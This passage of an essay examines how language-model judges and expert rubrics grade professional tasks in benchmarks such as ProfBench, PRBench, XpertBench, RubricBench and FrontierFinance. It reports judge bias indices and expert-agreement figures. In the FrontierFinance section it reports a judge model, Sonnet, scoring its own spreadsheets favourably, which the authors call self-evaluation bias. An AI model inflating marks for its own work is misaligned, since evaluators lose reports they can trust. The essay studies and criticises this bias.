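To measure whether judge models favour their own family, Wang and colleagues took the share of criteria that a judge marked as met and subtracted the share that experts marked as met, separately for each of the three models being graded. Their bias index is the highest of these differences minus the lowest, so it measures unequal treatment but not leniency towards all three models. GPT-4.1, for example, overrated all three by about 5 points, so its index is only 0.9.

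| Judge | Marks for o3 | Marks for DeepSeek-R1 | Marks for Grok 4 | Bias index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +5.5 | +4.6 | +5.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −14.5 | −2.1 | −0.7 | 13.8 |
| o3 (high effort) | +2.0 | +0.5 | +0.8 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −11.6 | −9.3 | −8.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | +0.7 | +2.5 | +1.8 | 1.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b (high effort) | +1.6 | −1.4 | +0.3 | 3.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b (mixed effort) | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

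The table shows little sign that judges favour themselves or models from the same company. Of the three models that marked their own answers, only o3 marked its own most favourably. Grok 4 marked DeepSeek-R1 most generously, and DeepSeek-R1 marked Grok 4 least harshly. GPT-4.1-nano, by far the most biased judge in the table, was biased against o3, another OpenAI model.

Most of the differences are also too small to mean much. Each figure comes from about 1,200 verdicts, and even a good judge's verdicts differ from the experts' roughly a fifth of the time, so an unbiased judge would typically get an index of about 2 by chance.

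This matters because ProfBench ranks judges by macro-F1 minus the bias index. gpt-oss-120b did better with more reasoning on physics, chemistry and style criteria, and with less on the others. Mixing the two settings gave the best overall result, but most of its advantage over high reasoning effort throughout comes from the bias index falling from 3.0 to 0.5. ProfBench also reports the mixture's result on the same answers used to choose it. The judge is still a sensible choice because running it on those answers costs $0.70, compared with $41 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

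Marking each criterion separately probably helps limit favouritism, because a judge biased towards a model's phrasing has less opportunity to reward it when checking only whether the answer gives a particular pH.

### PRBench: law and finance

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 600 finance tasks and 500 law tasks, with 19,356 criteria. The 182 contributors had law degrees or, in finance, a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. The tasks resemble questions from clients or colleagues, and the researchers discouraged exam questions. As in HealthBench, each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points.

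The researchers say each criterion should be objective, meaning that most readers would agree on it. They encouraged authors to hint at the country or state whose law applies, partly to make the criteria less subjective.

But a criterion can be easy to check and still reflect one expert's preference. One finance task asks how a bank can keep enough liquid assets during a fall in government bond prices without a forced sale. An answer earns 10 points for giving at least three numerical warning signs and another 10 for listing all four steps that the task's writer would take afterwards, such as borrowing against collateral on the same day. Any marker can count the steps, but an answer that lists only three gets none of the second 10 points, and neither does one with a different plan that another banker might prefer.

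At the end of the project, independent experts reviewed the criteria and accepted 93.9 percent of them as accurate, relevant and well constructed. A typical task has about 17 criteria, so they disputed about one per task. They were not asked whether any criteria were missing.

Two experts and three judge models then marked GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 101 tasks. The figures for the judge models are averages of their agreement with each expert.

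| Compared with an expert | Macro-F1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The other expert | 0.813 | 0.589 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.802 | 0.605 |
| o4-mini | 0.801 | 0.603 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.765 | 0.535 |

Akyürek and colleagues conclude that o4-mini and GPT-4.1 agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other, and they chose o4-mini because it was cheaper.

The two figures for the experts are inconsistent. For any set of yes-or-no verdicts, macro-F1 can be at most halfway between kappa and 1. A kappa of 0.589 allows a macro-F1 of no more than 0.795, but the paper reports 0.813. One of the figures must be wrong, or the researchers calculated them in different ways. If the macro-F1 is right, the experts' kappa was at least 0.626, and they agreed with each other slightly more than o4-mini agreed with them. The conclusion holds either way because the gap is small, but the figures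 can't show that the judge does better than a second expert.

The paper doesn't give separate agreement figures for law and finance, so it doesn't show which field is harder to mark. Its other results for the two fields are similar, with best scores of 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law, or 0.39 and 0.37 on the harder half of the tasks. That half consists of the tasks on which models had scored lowest, so low scores there are partly guaranteed. But lawyers used the extreme weights more often than finance experts did, so a single wrong verdict can change a law score more.

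Akyürek and colleagues also point out a weakness in the HealthBench formula, which they use for the main scores. Rewriting a reward as a penalty lowers the score even if the answer stays the same. For comparisons between categories of criteria, they instead measure how far an answer is from the lowest possible score to the highest:

adjusted score = (points − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

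The chest pain reply that scored 32 percent under the HealthBench formula earned 7 points on a scale from −8 to 22, so it would score 15/30, or 50 percent, under this one.

### What XpertBench filters out

*Xpertbench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, describes 1,346 tasks in finance, law, education, healthcare, computer science, engineering and applied sciences, and the humanities and social sciences. Most tasks have 15 to 40 criteria, according to the paper, but the average is only 17.

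Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the criteria from the question and an expert's reference answer. Experts then revised and weighted them, and at least one other expert reviewed the result.

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is given more guidance than the judges in the other two benchmarks. For each task, experts mark GPT-5's answer and explain every verdict, and senior experts check their work. The judge is given this marked example whenever it marks another model's answer to the same task. If a criterion requires "a clear explanation of the risk", the example shows how clear the experts expect it to be. This method requires experts to mark an answer to each task, so only 245 tasks have a marked example.

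The paper measures agreement by subtracting the share of comparisons on which the judge and experts disagreed from the share on which they agreed. The result was 52.0 percent, which would mean 76 percent agreement and 24 percent disagreement if there were no ties. The paper says the judge did much better than one without examples, but it doesn't give the other judge's result, so readers can't tell how much the examples helped.

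These are the scores of the two best models on the 245 tasks. The paper omits healthcare and computer science because the sample had too few tasks in those fields.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 73.3% | 84.7% |
| Law | 65.5% | 64.8% |
| Education | 58.0% | 59.3% |
| Engineering and applied sciences | 49.6% | 42.8% |
| Humanities and social sciences | 83.0% | 80.6% |

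As in ProfBench, a technical field has the lowest scores. The high scores in the humanities are harder to interpret because XpertBench includes only tasks with clearly definable criteria for success. It excludes edge cases, very specialised problems and tasks that rely on subjective preference. The humanities probably lost more to this filter than engineering did. The filter allows questions about which sources support a claim, but probably excludes questions about whether an interpretation of a poem is illuminating. The score of 83 percent therefore covers only humanities tasks that can be marked with a checklist. It may also be based on only about 20 tasks, if the sample kept the proportions of the full set.

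The same filter would remove important work in the other fields. Lawyers disagree about whether a client should settle, doctors about whether to operate on a frail patient, and analysts about whether a company deserves a lower credit rating. People often pay for an expert because the answer isn't clear. The paper doesn't report how many tasks the filter removed from each field, which would help show how much of each profession the benchmark leaves out.

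For ProfBench, Wang and colleagues also asked for questions that didn't need creative answers, because originality is hard to mark objectively. They had experts cut the source documents from an average of 142 pages per task to 25 so that they would fit into the models' limited memory. This removes much of the work of finding the relevant page. o3 scored 61.4 with the selected pages, 56.1 when it had to search the web instead, and 52.0 with neither.

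Such choices may help explain why experts agreed much more in ProfBench (0.912) than in PRBench (0.589), where tasks were supposed to require analysis, interpretation or creative thinking. The fields and graders also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. But high agreement on filtered tasks is weak evidence that experts would agree on the tasks the filter removed.

### Who should write the criteria

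Expert criteria are expensive, so it would help if models could write them. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,147 pairs of answers. A judge model had to pick the answer that people had preferred, using either no criteria, criteria it had written itself, or criteria that human annotators had written without seeing the answers.

| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
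|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

All seven judges did better with human criteria than with their own, by 22 to 28 percentage points. Asking the models for more criteria or for several rounds of revision barely helped. Gemini 3 Flash was right 75 percent of the time with only two human criteria, compared with 58 percent with its own full list.

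The machine-written lists missed about half or more of the points that people considered essential. One user asked only what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year". The human criteria required the answer to ask for the missing interest rate. The model's criteria checked the arithmetic instead, so an answer that assumed 3 percent passed and one that asked for the rate failed. Missing information also divided physicians most in HealthBench, which suggests that machine-written criteria could be particularly harmful in medicine.

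The gap is so large partly because Zhang and colleagues looked for difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. That is why some judges without criteria did worse than chance. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary answers. The tasks were also general, such as chat, coding and science questions, so the study doesn't directly show who should write criteria for law or medicine.

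Human criteria didn't remove all the errors, either. One judge noted that an answer failed a compulsory criterion, then chose it anyway for its better explanation. Marking each criterion separately and having a program add up the points, as PRBench does, prevents this mistake.

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on professional work in finance. Each of its 25 tasks requires a complete financial model in a spreadsheet, such as one for buying the games company Electronic Arts with borrowed money. Human experts took an average of 18 hours on the ten tasks they tried. A finance professional designed the rubrics, under which a spreadsheet scores zero if it uses the wrong company filing or financial year, and otherwise earns points in steps. In the Electronic Arts task, perfectly labelled sources earn 50 points, and one imprecise label reduces this to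 20.

With these rubrics, the marks of the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a correlation of 0.627 with the human marks, compared with 0.204 without them. This is a large improvement, but it may not be due to expertise. Without a rubric, the judge gave one overall score using a short general guide by someone with no financial background, whereas with the rubric it marked each category in turn. The gain could therefore come from the expert's knowledge, the extra detail or the division into parts. Testing a detailed rubric by a model or a non-expert would have helped to separate these. People also marked only 20 of the models' spreadsheets, too few to measure the gain precisely.

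Even with the rubric, the judge, Sonnet, was too lenient. It gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5 percent across all 25 tasks, while people gave it 70.9 percent on the ten they marked. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 83.0 percent from the judge and 61.8 percent from people. Sonnet also gave its own spreadsheets 84.0 percent, slightly more than it gave those of Opus, a larger model. Krumdick and colleagues call this significant self-evaluation bias and leave Sonnet out of part of their analysis. Their suspicion is reasonable, but no human marked Sonnet's spreadsheets, so we can't tell how much of its mark was undeserved.

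A model can also gain an advantage if it wrote the criteria. Wang and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, because Gemini 2.5 Pro generated both its criteria and its reference answers, and then scored far higher than other models. A neutral judge can't correct this, because it would still apply criteria that reflect one model's standards. XpertBench reduces the risk by having experts revise a model's draft. But the experts may find it easier to correct the draft than to notice what is missing from it, and RubricBench suggests that omissions are a major weakness of machine-written criteria.

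### Rewriting the question instead

For its 2026 question sets in medicine and law, the Russian technology company Yandex rewrote questions until independent experts agreed on one answer, instead of listing criteria for open questions. This turns subjective questions into objective ones before any model is tested.

For example, the open-ended question about chest pain asks for a plan for the next hour. A rewritten version could add that the heart attack involves the right side of the heart and ask which common drug for chest pain could make the patient's blood pressure collapse. All cardiologists should then answer "nitrates".

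Marking becomes easy and consistent, because nobody has to choose weights and a judge model has to check, at most, whether two answers mean the same thing. Having several experts answer independently should also catch many mistakes in the answer key, like those TheoPhysEval reports in its specialists' solutions. It can't catch a mistake that all the experts make, and a legal answer can go out of date when the law changes, as one of LEXam's reference answers seems to have done.

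However, rewriting a question does part of the expert's work. Adding a missing detail can bring experts to agree, but the model then no longer has to ask for it, as happens when the gaps in HealthBench's conversations are closed. If experts disagree because the profession is divided, the only options are to narrow the question or drop it. Grading a single answer also gives no credit for the process and doesn't measure how well a model explains a risk or puts a plan in order.

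Rubrics let a benchmark test more of this work. They can give credit for asking for missing details, putting treatments in a sensible order or adding an unrequested warning. However, each task can take an expert 10 to 20 hours, as in ProfBench, and the score depends on one author's list of criteria and on a judge whose verdicts differ from those of experts in a fair number of cases.

In its property law exam, GPT-4 missed the rule about reserving a right for a neighbour unless the question named it. Rewriting the question to have one agreed answer would probably have meant pointing towards the rule, which could have hidden this weakness.
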